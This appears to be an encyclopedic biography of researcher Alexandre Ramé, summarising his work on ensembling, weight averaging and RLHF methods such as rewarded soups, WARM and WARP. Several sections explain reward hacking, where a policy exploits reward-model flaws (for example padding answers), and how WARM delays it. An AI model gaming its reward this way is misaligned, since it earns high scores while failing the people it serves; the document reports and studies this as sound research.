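# Alexandre Ramé: from a Sorbonne doctorate on ensembling to post-training research at Google DeepMind

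## Who is Alexandre Ramé, and how did he come to Google DeepMind?

Alexandre Ramé is a French machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, where he works on the Gemma family of language models. He received his doctorate from Sorbonne Université in Paris in October 2023. Most of his papers are about training several neural networks to differ from one another, then combining them to get better results than any one of them gives alone. He often combines them by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. He first applied this approach to image classifiers that had to handle unfamiliar pictures. Since 2023 he has applied it mainly to language models, in papers known as rewarded soups, WARM and WARP.

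### Heuritech

Ramé began publishing in 2017 at Heuritech, a Paris company that applies machine learning to fashion. Two machine-learning PhDs from Sorbonne University founded the company in 2013, and by its own account it served various industries before turning to fashion. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks* (Ramé, 2023), he thanks his former Heuritech colleagues and says he discovered deep learning there. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

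The first paper, *Leveraging Weakly Annotated Data for Fashion Image Retrieval and Label Prediction* (Corbière, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2017), dealt with a shortage of labelled images. The team collected about 1.3 million product images from shopping sites and used the shops' descriptions as labels, including words such as "xl" and "cm" that can't be seen in a picture. They trained a network to predict one word of the description from the image, then tested it on a public benchmark for finding the same garment in other photographs. The right item was among the first 20 results 78.1% of the time, against 48% for a network with only standard image training and 76.4% for FashionNet, which had trained on the benchmark's own images. Some of that success probably came from the human models often wearing the same outfit in every shot. When the team cropped the images to the garment alone, the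 figure fell to 64%.

Ramé was first author of the next paper, *OMNIA Faster R-CNN* (Rame, Garreau and colleagues, 2018). An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. It learns from pictures in which people have already boxed every object of every category. Ramé and his colleagues wanted to train one detector on two datasets with different categories. Modanet has 55,176 fashion photographs with labels for 13 kinds of item. COCO has everyday scenes with labels for bottles and fire hydrants but hardly any for clothes. If you simply pool the two, every unlabelled dress in COCO trains the detector to treat dresses as background.

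To get around this, the team trained one detector per dataset and used each to fill in the labels missing from the other dataset. They then trained a final detector on the combined data. This training treated predictions with a confidence above 0.9 as true labels and ignored those below 0.2. For predictions in between, it only lowered the scores of categories that the object almost certainly did not belong to. On fashion items in a third set of images, the standard accuracy score (mean average precision) rose from 45.5% to 57.4%.

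The same paper already involves the problem that later took up most of his doctorate. Modanet's pictures are high-resolution shots of one person posing, while pictures on social media can show anything. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. Ramé and colleagues also tested a severe case, in which a car detector trained on computer-generated images had to work on photographs of real streets. Their method raised the score from 39.6 to 44.9. It turned two specialist models into one generalist by using predictions as training data, rather than by averaging weights, which came later.

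Ramé's last Heuritech paper, *CoRe* (2020), overlapped with his doctorate. In it, he, Arthur Douillard and Charles Ollion predicted the exact colour of a garment as red, green and blue values, whereas earlier systems had picked from a list of colour names. Averaging the pixels of a striped shirt gives a muddy neutral tone, so their network first identified the main colours and then estimated each one separately. The paper came out at a workshop in 2022 and listed both Heuritech and Sorbonne Université as affiliations for Ramé and Douillard. Ollion had worked on all of Ramé's Heuritech papers.

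### The doctorate in Paris

Ramé's doctoral supervisor was Matthieu Cord, a professor at Sorbonne Université and principal scientist at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo. In his thesis, Ramé thanks Cord for three years of guidance, which puts the start around the autumn of 2020. Ramé belonged to MLIA, a machine-learning group at ISIR, the university's institute for intelligent systems and robotics. ISIR's page *Alexandre Rame* still lists him as a doctoral student.

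The thesis is about neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions. Each function multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and then usually applies a small non-linear step. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Most people now start with a network already pre-trained on a vast general collection of data, rather than with random weights, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task.

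An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, usually by averaging them. For example, one network might look at a photograph of a cow and give "cow" a probability of 0.80 and "camel" 0.19, while a second gives 0.40 and 0.55. The second network is wrong, but the averages are 0.60 and 0.37, so the ensemble answers correctly. This works only when the networks make different mistakes, and running two networks takes twice as much computing power as running one. The words "diverse" and "efficient" in the title of the thesis refer to these two concerns. Weight averaging avoids the extra computation because it leaves a single network to run.

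Distribution shift supplied the test. On the slides for his defence, Ramé (2023) uses the example of cancer detection, with some hospitals in the training data and others in the test. Formally, the joint distribution of inputs *X* and correct answers *Y* differs between the two:

*P*<sub>train</sub>(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*<sub>test</sub>(*X*, *Y*)

The inputs may look different, as they would with another hospital's scanner, or the relation between input and answer may change. His thesis also mentions images from social media, where trends change quickly. This example would have been familiar to someone from Heuritech.

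dblp's *Alexandre Ramé*, his entry in a computer-science bibliography, shows who worked with him on what. He wrote DICE (2021), which penalises networks in an ensemble for carrying redundant information, with Cord alone. Rémy Sun joined them for MixMo (2021), which fits several small networks inside one large one, and led a follow-up the next year. With Corentin Dancette he wrote Fishr (2022), a training method for cases where the relation between input and answer changes. Matthieu Kirchmeyer was second author of DiWA (2022), the paper in which Ramé turned to averaging the weights of many fine-tuned networks.

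He also worked on projects led by others. Douillard, by then a fellow doctoral student, led DyTox (2022), on networks that learn new tasks one after another. Ramé and Guillaume Couairon were among the co-authors. Mustafa Shukor led two papers on models that handle both images and text. Cord co-authored all three papers.

During his doctorate, Ramé did an internship at Meta with the researcher David Lopez-Paz, which he describes in his acknowledgements as total immersion in a stimulating place to work. The thesis doesn't give dates for the internship, but it was probably in 2022, since the paper he wrote with Lopez-Paz on a method they named model ratatouille first appeared that December. The method reuses networks that others have already fine-tuned for different tasks as varied starting points for a new task. Their co-authors were Kartik Ahuja, Jianyu Zhang, Cord and Léon Bottou, a principal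 scientist at Meta. Ramé thanks Ahuja in particular for grasping his ideas "en un éclair" (in a flash).

### From images to language models

Until 2023 nearly all of his own papers were about images. That changed with the training of chatbots, which the defence slides divide into three stages. A network first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model, called the policy here, writes whole answers and receives a score for each. Training shifts its weights towards answers that score well, so nobody has to write example answers for it to copy.

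Having people score every answer would be far too slow, so a second network, the reward model, does the scoring. It learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the labellers are inconsistent, with agreement of only about 65% according to Ramé's slides. The policy can also gain a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what people wanted, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if the labellers slightly preferred long answers, the policy may learn to pad its answers.

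The concluding slides of Ramé's defence treat distribution shift and badly specified rewards as two kinds of mismatch between training and use, and propose combining diverse models as a remedy for both. His first attempt to apply this remedy to rewards was rewarded soups, which he and his Paris colleagues released in June 2023. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of a model for each of several rewards, then mixes the copies' weights. Couairon, Dancette, Shukor, Jean-Baptiste Gaya, Laure Soulier and Cord worked on it with him. In the acknowledgements, he calls the paper a fine illustration of what the group had achieved together, and compares the group to an ensemble in which different profiles make up for each other's limits.

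He defended the thesis on 11 October 2023. Graham Taylor of the University of Guelph and Christian Wolf of Naver Labs were the *rapporteurs*, the outside experts who report on a French thesis before its defence. The examiners were Cordelia Schmid of Inria and Google, Bottou of Meta, Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Patrick Gallinari of Sorbonne Université and Criteo. Cord took part as thesis director and Lopez-Paz as a guest. The jury had strong ties to industry. Bottou had co-written model ratatouille with him and Gallinari had co-written DiWA, but neither *rapporteur* had published with him.

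The French machine-learning community recognised Ramé's thesis the next summer. SSFAM, the French learned society for machine learning, and AFRIF, its counterpart for pattern recognition, held their conferences together in Lille on 1–3 July 2024 (GdR IASIS, 2024). CAP and RFIAP's *Program* (2024) has a session for the two societies' thesis prizes on the morning of 2 July. The detailed listing by CAp, the machine-learning half of the event, shows a prize-giving followed by talks on four theses, including Ramé's. He had fifteen minutes, two of the others had five each and the fourth had twenty-five. That looks more like a main prize than a mention, presumably SSFAM's, though the programme does not list who won which prize. SSFAM's prize is for outstanding doctoral research in machine learning, according to CRIStAL's *SSFAM 2025 Thesis Prize* (2025), a Lille laboratory's notice about the following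 year's winners.

Ramé (2024) kept his thesis title for the Lille talk but rearranged the contents. Half of the talk was now about RLHF, and two of the papers in that half, WARM and WARP, came from Google DeepMind, his new employer.

### Google DeepMind

Ramé must have been working with the Google DeepMind group within about three months of receiving his doctorate, because WARM, his first paper with them, appeared in January 2024. WARM averages the weights of several reward models to get one that is harder to hack. His co-authors were Nino Vieillard, Léonard Hussenot, Robert Dadashi, Geoffrey Cideron, Olivier Bachem and Johan Ferret.

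All six of Ramé's WARM co-authors had already worked together on a 2023 paper about using reinforcement learning to make summaries factually consistent. Ferret, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists the paper among his publications. His doctorate, at Google Brain and Inria Lille, was also on reinforcement learning, particularly on working out which of a system's actions deserve credit for a reward. Ramé's background was in computer vision and combining networks. Rewarded soups was his only earlier work that overlapped with theirs, and it most likely explains why he fitted in, although neither he nor Ferret has described how he was hired.

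Most of the same people worked on WARP (June 2024), which averages policies, whereas WARM averages reward models. Pier Giuseppe Sessa and Douillard were among the additions. A month later Sessa was first author of BOND, a method that trains a model to give a single answer about as good as the best of several attempts. Ramé is sixth of BOND's twenty authors, so it should not count as his own paper in the way that WARM and WARP do. In October 2024 Cideron led a paper on distillation, the training of a student model to imitate a teacher. Ramé is listed last, a position that in machine learning often goes to whoever supervised the work.

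The longest of these working relationships is with Douillard. It began at Heuritech and continued in Cord's team. In January 2025 Ramé co-authored Douillard's *Streaming DiLoCo*, a paper on training a language model across separate groups of machines that exchange little data.

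## What did his doctoral research show about combining neural networks?

Ramé's main doctoral finding was that averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model often gives the benefit of an ensemble without the need to run more than one network. The benefit is largest when the test images look different from the training images, but it disappears when the relation between image and answer has changed.

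Diversity and efficiency, the two aims in the title of his thesis, conflict with each other. Networks that share most of their weights take less compute to run but tend to make the same mistakes. Diversity is also not enough by itself. Ramé points out that networks that guessed at random would be very diverse, but their ensemble would be useless.

### Why differences between models matter

Suppose you train the same network many times, changing only incidental things such as the order of the examples. On any one test image, the predictions will scatter. The bias is the distance between their average and the right answer. The variance measures how widely single predictions scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how far two networks tend to stray from it in the same direction. For an ensemble of *M* such networks, the expected squared error is

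error = bias² + variance/*M* + ((*M* − 1)/*M*) × covariance

with each term averaged over the test images. Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano published this formula in 1996.

If the variance is 1, a single network has an error of 1 on top of its squared bias. With four networks and a covariance of 0.2, the last two terms come to 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. If the covariance is 0.8, they come to 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85. Adding more networks to the second ensemble hardly helps, because this total can never fall below the covariance of 0.8, so even a thousand networks would do worse than the four in the first ensemble. The bias stays the same however many networks you combine.

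DiWA connected this formula to the two kinds of distribution shift, which other researchers had named diversity shift (the inputs look different) and correlation shift (the relation between input and answer changes). The usual test for correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label during training is reversed in the test.

Under simplifying assumptions, including extremely wide networks, they proved that diversity shift raises the variance and correlation shift raises the bias. The first result is fairly intuitive. Training on photographs does little to determine what a network predicts for sketches, so networks that agree on photographs can disagree on sketches. Averaging reduces this variance, but if every network has learned to rely on colour, averaging them doesn't remove that bias.

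### DICE

Some earlier methods pushed the members of an ensemble to give different predictions, which tends to make each one less accurate, since they should all predict the same right answer. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) wanted members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons", so they worked on the features, the internal description of an image that a network computes just before it chooses a class.

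Two networks in an ensemble that classify a photograph of a cow next to a red gate both need to detect the cow's shape, but if both also detect the gate, they may make the same mistake. DICE trains an extra network, the discriminator, which receives one set of features from each member, along with the class. It learns to tell whether the two sets come from the same photograph or from two different photographs of cows. The cow's shape doesn't help, because it appears in both cases, but a gate in both sets suggests a single photograph. DICE also trains the members to make the discriminator fail, which pushes at least one of them to leave the gate out of its features.

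Mathematically, the penalty reduces *I*(*Z*<sub>1</sub>; *Z*<sub>2</sub> | *Y*), the information that the features *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> share beyond the class *Y*. Penalising all shared information would also remove what the members need to recognise the class. A second penalty discourages each member from keeping image details unrelated to the class.

Ramé and Cord tested DICE on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. One ordinary network scored 71.28%, four trained independently scored 77.38%, and four trained with DICE scored 77.92%. Five DICE networks (78.41%) did about as well as seven independent ones (78.36%). Most of the improvement over a single network therefore came from using an ensemble, and DICE added about half a point. The strength of the penalty needed tuning, because too strong a penalty reduced the members' accuracy by more than the extra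 diversity could make up for.

### MixMo

DICE did not reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble. *MixMo* (Ramé, Sun and Cord, 2021) did so by fitting two networks inside one, using the fact that large networks leave much of their capacity unused. During training, the network takes two images at once. Each image goes through its own first layer, then the results are mixed and sent through a shared core to two output layers, one for each image. The network has to keep the two images apart to get both answers right, so two subnetworks form in the shared weights. After training, the network takes the same image twice and averages its two predictions, which requires little more computation than running a single network.

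This design came from MIMO, a method by Marton Havasi and colleagues that adds the two encoded images together. MixMo instead pastes a rectangular patch of one onto the other, an idea taken from CutMix, a training technique that does this with unencoded images. On CIFAR-100, MixMo scored 85.40%, against 83.06% for MIMO and 81.63% for an ordinary network of the same size. However, CutMix alone brought the ordinary network to 84.05%, so much of the gain may come from the patches rather than the ensemble.

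Training MixMo to its best scores took about four times as long. It needs wide networks, and even those could fit only two subnetworks. Adding a third made each subnetwork, and the ensemble, less accurate. Ramé moved MixMo to an appendix of his thesis because it did not fit the practice of starting from a pre-trained model, which had become standard by then.

### DiWA

Weight averaging does fit that practice, but it's not obvious that it should work. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 2 multiply the input by 4, and so do weights of −2 and −2, but averaging the two sets gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights always outputs zero. If the two networks' weights are instead close together, such as 2 and 2 in one and 2.2 and 1.8 in the other, they multiply the input by 4 and 3.96, which average to 3.98. The averaged weights,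 2.1 and 1.9, multiply it by 3.99. Halving the distance between the two sets of weights cuts the difference between averaging outputs and averaging weights to a quarter.

A real network has millions of weights and non-linear steps between its layers, but the same rule holds when the weights are close enough. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used it to extend the ensemble formula to weight averaging:

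error = bias² + variance/*M* + ((*M* − 1)/*M*) × covariance + O(Δ²)

The new term, called locality, grows with the square of the distance Δ between the individual weights and their average. So the networks should make different mistakes, which lowers the covariance, but their weights should not be too far apart.

Starting from the same pre-trained model makes it possible to average networks' weights. In 2020, Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang found that if you fine-tune the same pre-trained model twice, separately, the models on the straight line between the two results also perform well, a property called linear mode connectivity. The usual explanation is that pre-training leads both runs into the same broad valley of low error, and fine-tuning doesn't take them out of it. Ramé and colleagues relied on this property instead of keeping the weights strictly close. That goes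 beyond what their formula guarantees, so they tested it by experiment and found that the weight average did slightly better than an ensemble of the same networks.

Earlier methods such as SWAD, by Junbum Cha and colleagues, averaged weights saved at different points in a single training run. Cha's team thought this worked because it finds a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. Ramé and colleagues pointed out that a method designed to find flat regions directly did worse under distribution shift. In their view, weight averaging works because it imitates an ensemble, so more varied networks should help.

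DiWA therefore uses separate runs. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the size of each training step, then keep only the best version. DiWA averages all the versions, or adds them one at a time and keeps those that improve the average on held-out data. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues had recently introduced almost the same procedure under the name model soups, and Ramé's team credited them. DiWA added the explanation and the tests on different domains.

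Those tests used DomainBed, a benchmark that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published to compare methods fairly under distribution shift. Its five main datasets each contain several domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, while TerraIncognita has camera-trap pictures of wild animals from four locations. Each domain in turn serves as the test while the network trains on the others. Every method starts from the same pre-trained ResNet-50 network and gets the same number of attempts at choosing settings. When the benchmark came out, no existing method consistently beat ordinary training.

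DiWA averaged 67.6% over the five datasets with 20 networks and 68.0% with 60, compared with 66.9% for SWAD, the previous record. Part of that lead came from a better starting point. Before fine-tuning the whole network, Ramé and colleagues trained its final layer alone and started every run from the result. With the same start, simple averaging along a single run reached 67.1%. Without it, DiWA reached only 67.1% even with 60 networks, hardly more than SWAD. Using separate runs therefore added closer to half a point than the full point in the headline comparison.

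The averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks when the settings varied too much between runs or the final layers started from different random weights. As the theory predicted, DiWA also did not help on Colored MNIST.

### Fishr

Ramé had already tried a different approach to correlation shift. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) trained a single network to learn in a similar way from every training domain. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, and Fishr penalises differences between domains in how much these gradients vary. It averaged 70.8% on seven DomainBed datasets, against 68.7% for ordinary training, but about three quarters of that gain came from one dataset, Colored MNIST. These scores can't be compared with DiWA's, because they cover more datasets and the settings were chosen using data from the test domain. Ramé put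 Fishr in an appendix too, since it doesn't combine networks, and his later thesis work stayed with ensembles and weight averaging.

### Model ratatouille

DiWA's networks all start from the same weights, which limits how different they can become. At the same time, people were sharing more and more fine-tuned versions of the same pre-trained models online. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, used such versions as a source of diversity. The name refers to the dish, which uses up leftover vegetables and is better if you cook each one separately before mixing them. The method has five steps:

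1. Take a pre-trained model.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on each of several auxiliary tasks, or download copies that others have already fine-tuned.
3. Replace the final layer of each copy with one trained for the target task on top of the original pre-trained model.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
5. Average the weights of all the copies.

Others had already reused models in this way. Inter-training fine-tunes a model on one auxiliary task and then on the target, so the result depends heavily on choosing a good auxiliary task. Fusing, which Leshem Choshen and colleagues developed around the same time, averages the auxiliary models before fine-tuning on the target. Ramé and colleagues thought this lost the models' diversity too early, so they left the averaging until the end.

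For each DomainBed dataset, they used the other four as auxiliary tasks. They trained 20 networks for OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Sixteen had first trained on one of the other datasets, four networks per dataset, and the remaining four came straight from the pre-trained model. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, with the final layer initialized the same way throughout.

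| Method | Networks to run | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best of 20 runs | 1 | 65.6% |
| Inter-training, best of 20 runs | 1 | 65.6% |
| Fusing, best of 20 runs | 1 | 65.8% |
| Ensemble of 20 ordinary networks | 20 | 67.2% |
| DiWA / model soups, 20 networks averaged | 1 | 67.6% |
| Ensemble of 20 inter-trained networks | 20 | 67.8% |
| Model ratatouille, 20 networks averaged | 1 | 68.1% |

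With 60 networks, ratatouille scored 68.3% on DomainBed, compared with 68.0% for DiWA. Each was the best result on the benchmark when its paper appeared, but DomainBed requires a fairly small network, so the scores don't show what current image models can do.

Most of ratatouille's half-point lead over DiWA came from PACS and OfficeHome, and the differences on the other three datasets were 0.4 points or less. Ratatouille also had more labelled data. Some of it resembled the test images, since DomainNet, one of the auxiliary datasets, contains paintings and OfficeHome has an art domain. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a separate test on OfficeHome's art images, the best average combined networks that had trained on DomainNet with about as many that had started directly from the pre-trained model. Using only networks that had trained on DomainNet did worse.

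Ratatouille's advantage was clearest on TerraIncognita, where the auxiliary datasets had little in common with the camera-trap pictures. Inter-training and fusing both scored 46.7%, below ordinary fine-tuning at 50.4%, while ratatouille reached 51.8%. So a poor choice of auxiliary task did much less damage when it affected only some of the networks in the average.

All this depends on linear mode connectivity surviving the detour through different tasks. For two sets of weights θ<sub>a</sub> and θ<sub>b</sub>, Ramé and colleagues required that, for every λ between 0 and 1,

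accuracy((1 − λ)θ<sub>a</sub> + λθ<sub>b</sub>) ≳ (1 − λ) accuracy(θ<sub>a</sub>) + λ accuracy(θ<sub>b</sub>)

In words, a weighted average of the two models should be at least about as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. This usually held, even when the target was OfficeHome and one of the two models had first trained on RxRx, a medical dataset with very different images. But it failed when RxRx was the auxiliary task and the target was TerraIncognita or Camelyon, another medical dataset. They concluded that either the auxiliary task or the target must be reasonably close to what the model learned in pre-training, though they did not claim to understand exactly when averaging fails.

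The gains were also smaller when the test images came from the same domains as the training images. Networks disagree less there, so averaging has less variance to remove, and it may be better to pick the single best starting point. This difference also makes it hard to choose which networks to average. On TerraIncognita, keeping only networks that helped on familiar data gave 49.2% accuracy, while averaging all of them gave 51.8%.

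Ramé and colleagues hoped that people would develop neural networks as they do open-source software, by copying a shared model, improving it on their own data and merging the results. For the time being, everyone would have to start from the same pre-trained model. Methods for matching the neurons of unrelated networks might remove that requirement, but they had not yet improved accuracy. In the last chapter of his thesis, on rewarded soups, Ramé kept the shared starting model but varied the reward.

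## How did he bring weight averaging to the alignment of language models?

Ramé applied weight averaging to both models trained in RLHF, the policy and the reward model. Rewarded soups averages policies trained for different goals, WARM averages reward models, and WARP averages policies trained for the same goal. Tests by other groups in 2026 suggest that averaging policies works when the training runs are closely related but can fail badly otherwise.

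### Rewarded soups

Ordinary RLHF trains one policy on one reward model, although people disagree about what makes a good answer. Some want an assistant that avoids anything risky, while others find its refusals evasive. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rewarded soups* that no single model can suit everyone. Developers usually aim for a consensus, which tends to represent marginalised groups badly. They also fix the balance between competing preferences before training, so it reflects their own. Ramé and his colleagues wanted people to choose the balance after training, when they could compare the results, because they thought this would be fairer and make the value judgements easier to see.

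The obvious way to offer that choice is to train a separate policy for every mixture of rewards, such as 90% helpfulness and 10% caution, then 80% and 20%. In steps of ten percentage points, this takes 11 training runs for two rewards and 286 for four.

Rewarded soups needs only one run per reward. Each run starts from the same model and produces its own weights, θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>N</sub>. The user's policy is then

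θ = λ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>N</sub>θ<sub>N</sub>

where the coefficients λ are zero or more and add up to 1. Changing them takes no further training.

This relies on linear mode connectivity, which now has to hold for every reward. Suppose one policy scores 10 for completeness and 4 for accuracy, and another scores 4 and 10. Averaging their weights equally should then give a policy that scores at least 7 on both.

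Ramé and colleagues also hoped that the mixtures would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy the same training could produce would do better on one reward without doing worse on another. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front. If the mixtures cover the front, one of them is best for anyone whose preferences amount to a weighted sum of the rewards. The team proved that this approximately holds in a simplified case that is realistic when the weights stay close together, and relied on experiments for other cases.

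In one experiment, they trained Meta's language model LLaMA-7B to summarise Reuters news stories, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Mixtures of the two resulting policies scored above the straight line between the two policies' scores, and came close to policies trained separately for each balance of rewards. On a measure of how far a set of results falls short of an ideal point, where lower is better, the mixtures scored 0.367 and the separate policies 0.340. On Reddit posts the mixtures were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186.

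They also tested an image generator, using two reward models for aesthetic taste. One, called *ava*, was trained on a standard dataset of rated photographs, and the other, *cafe*, on a mix of real-life and manga images. The team generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a copy of the generator on the rest. Mixing 10% or 20% of the *cafe* weights into the *ava* generator improved its scores on both rewards, including the one it had specialised in. Here the soups also beat training on a blend of the two rewards.

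Ramé and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum can't express every preference. For example, someone might accept any style of answer as long as it contains nothing false. They also worried that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and worsen political polarisation. They therefore favoured personalisation within limits, perhaps by mixing only policies whose rewards someone had carefully inspected. Any of those rewards may still be open to hacking.

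### WARM

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score that a reward model gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. For each comparison in which someone preferred one answer, *y*<sup>+</sup>, to another, *y*<sup>−</sup>, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that choice,

*P*(*y*<sup>+</sup> preferred to *y*<sup>−</sup>) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sup>−</sup>))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it is 88%.

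In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons why policies can exploit a reward model. The first is distribution shift. The reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, but the policy's answers keep changing during training, so the reward model scores text that looks less and less like the answers it learned from. If it wrongly gives some of that text a high score, the policy will produce more of it.

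The second reason is that the labels are inconsistent. Labellers get tired or misunderstand the task, and may fall back on simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points or politeness. The labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

WARM starts several reward models from the same language model, trains them on the same comparisons, and averages their weights. The runs differ in their settings and the order of the data. They can also start from different points in the language model's earlier fine-tuning, a variant the team named Baklava. The policy then trains against the averaged reward model.

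The argument about distribution shift comes from DiWA. Reward models disagree more on unfamiliar answers, and averaging their weights cancels some of their individual errors, as an ensemble also does. To see how the two methods differ, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs. The weight average evidently memorised less than an ensemble of the same models. It reproduced fewer of the false labels and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but it was more accurate on summaries from new sources.

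They explained this with a simplified network whose first part detects features of an answer and whose second part weights each feature. Suppose a run learns to use a particular feature with probability *p*. In a large ensemble, a fraction *p* of the networks use the feature, so its influence on the average score is proportional to *p*. In a weight average, the first part detects the feature at strength *p* and the second part also gives it a weight of *p*, so its influence is proportional to *p*².

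If every run learns a feature, *p* is 1 and both methods keep it in full. If only one run in ten learns it, its influence falls to 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the weight average. Memorising a false label usually depends on accidental details that differ from run to run, so weight averaging removes most of its influence. The calculation assumes very many runs and features that don't overlap, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

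It also shows what WARM can't fix. In an example from Ramé and colleagues, all the reward models have learned to prefer long answers, so *p* is 1 for length and the bias survives. This matters because every run is likely to learn simple cues like length. An ensemble would keep the bias too, but unlike WARM, it can combine models with different architectures, and disagreement between its members can indicate that a score is unreliable.

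The main experiments were on summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, replaced human labellers in choosing the better summary in each training pair. The team trained one policy against an average of six reward models and another against the best single reward model. PaLM-L preferred the first policy's summaries 79.4% of the time. Because PaLM-L had also labelled the training data, this shows that the first policy followed PaLM-L's preferences more faithfully. Earlier research had found that PaLM-L's judgements were similar to people's, but no people judged these summaries.

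To check for reward hacking, the team scored the policy with a separate, larger reward model that took no part in the training. When the policy was trained with a single reward model, this score rose and then collapsed. WARM raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. An average of two models also beat an ensemble of two. The team did not test larger ensembles in this way because of the computing resources they required.

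WARM still has to train several reward models, although the policy uses only the one made by averaging their weights. The extra training matters less if developers would have tried several settings anyway, as they often do.

A more basic objection is that many rewards no longer come from a learned model. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare the answer with the correct one or run the code against tests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, describe reinforcement learning on such rewards as the dominant form of post-training for language models. This kind of training has no reward models to average, and WARM can't help if the tests are flawed. WARM remains relevant to things a program can't easily check, such as whether a summary is good or an answer is tactful. Averaging policies, by contrast, doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

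### WARP

Even with a good reward model, RLHF can make a policy forget abilities from pre-training. To limit this, developers usually train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ anchor)

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of a reference model, the anchor, which is normally the model before reinforcement learning. A large β keeps the policy from learning much, while a small one may let it forget more and start hacking the reward. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tried to get more reward for the same KL by merging weights at three points.

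The first merge happens during training. After each step, the anchor moves 1% of the way towards the current policy:

θ<sub>anchor</sub> ← 0.99 θ<sub>anchor</sub> + 0.01 θ<sub>policy</sub>

This makes the anchor a moving average of the policy's past weights, which keeps the policy close to its starting point early on and gradually lets it move away. In experiments with Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the reward with a fixed anchor levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. (The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences matter.) With no penalty, the reward rose sharply, but KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, mostly through reward hacking. The moving anchor did at least as well as the fixed ones at low KL and eventually reached higher rewards.

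The second merge combines policies from separate runs, each with its own moving anchor. The two runs in the main experiments differed only in the order of the prompts. The changes they made to the starting weights were almost at right angles to each other, so ordinary averaging produces a smaller change. If both changes have length 1, their average has a length of only about 0.71, so the merged policy lies closer to the starting weights and loses some of the reward.

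Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc between the two changes instead of a straight line. With an angle Ω between them and a coefficient λ, it gives

θ = θ<sub>start</sub> + (sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω) δ<sub>1</sub> + (sin(λΩ)/sin Ω) δ<sub>2</sub>

When two changes at a right angle are mixed equally, this multiplies each by 0.71 rather than 0.5, so the combined change has length 1 again. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either original. It also earned more than an ordinary average, though with slightly higher KL divergence.

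The third merge brings KL back down by moving the result part of the way towards the start:

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − η)θ<sub>start</sub> + ηθ<sub>merged</sub>

WARP usually sets η to 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change. For small changes, the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the start, while KL grows roughly with the square of that distance. By that rule, the new policy would keep about 30% of the extra reward and 9% of the KL. In the experiments, varying η gave better trade-offs between reward and KL than stopping either of the original runs early.

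The new policy then becomes the starting point for another round of all three merges. The reward at a given KL rose with each of the five rounds, but by less each time. The team was using its largest reward model, so it could not check for hacking with a bigger one as it had for WARM. A higher reward might not mean better answers, so the team also compared the answers directly with those of models from the French company Mistral. In the table, a positive score means the judgements favoured the Gemma model, with 0.5 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" and 1.5 for "much better".

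| Version of Gemma 7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google's 1.1 release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, second round | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A single run with the moving anchor only matched the existing release, so the improvement, which was modest and stopped after the third round, came from the later merges and the repetition. WARP also did better than the release on six standard tests. The biggest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.8%.

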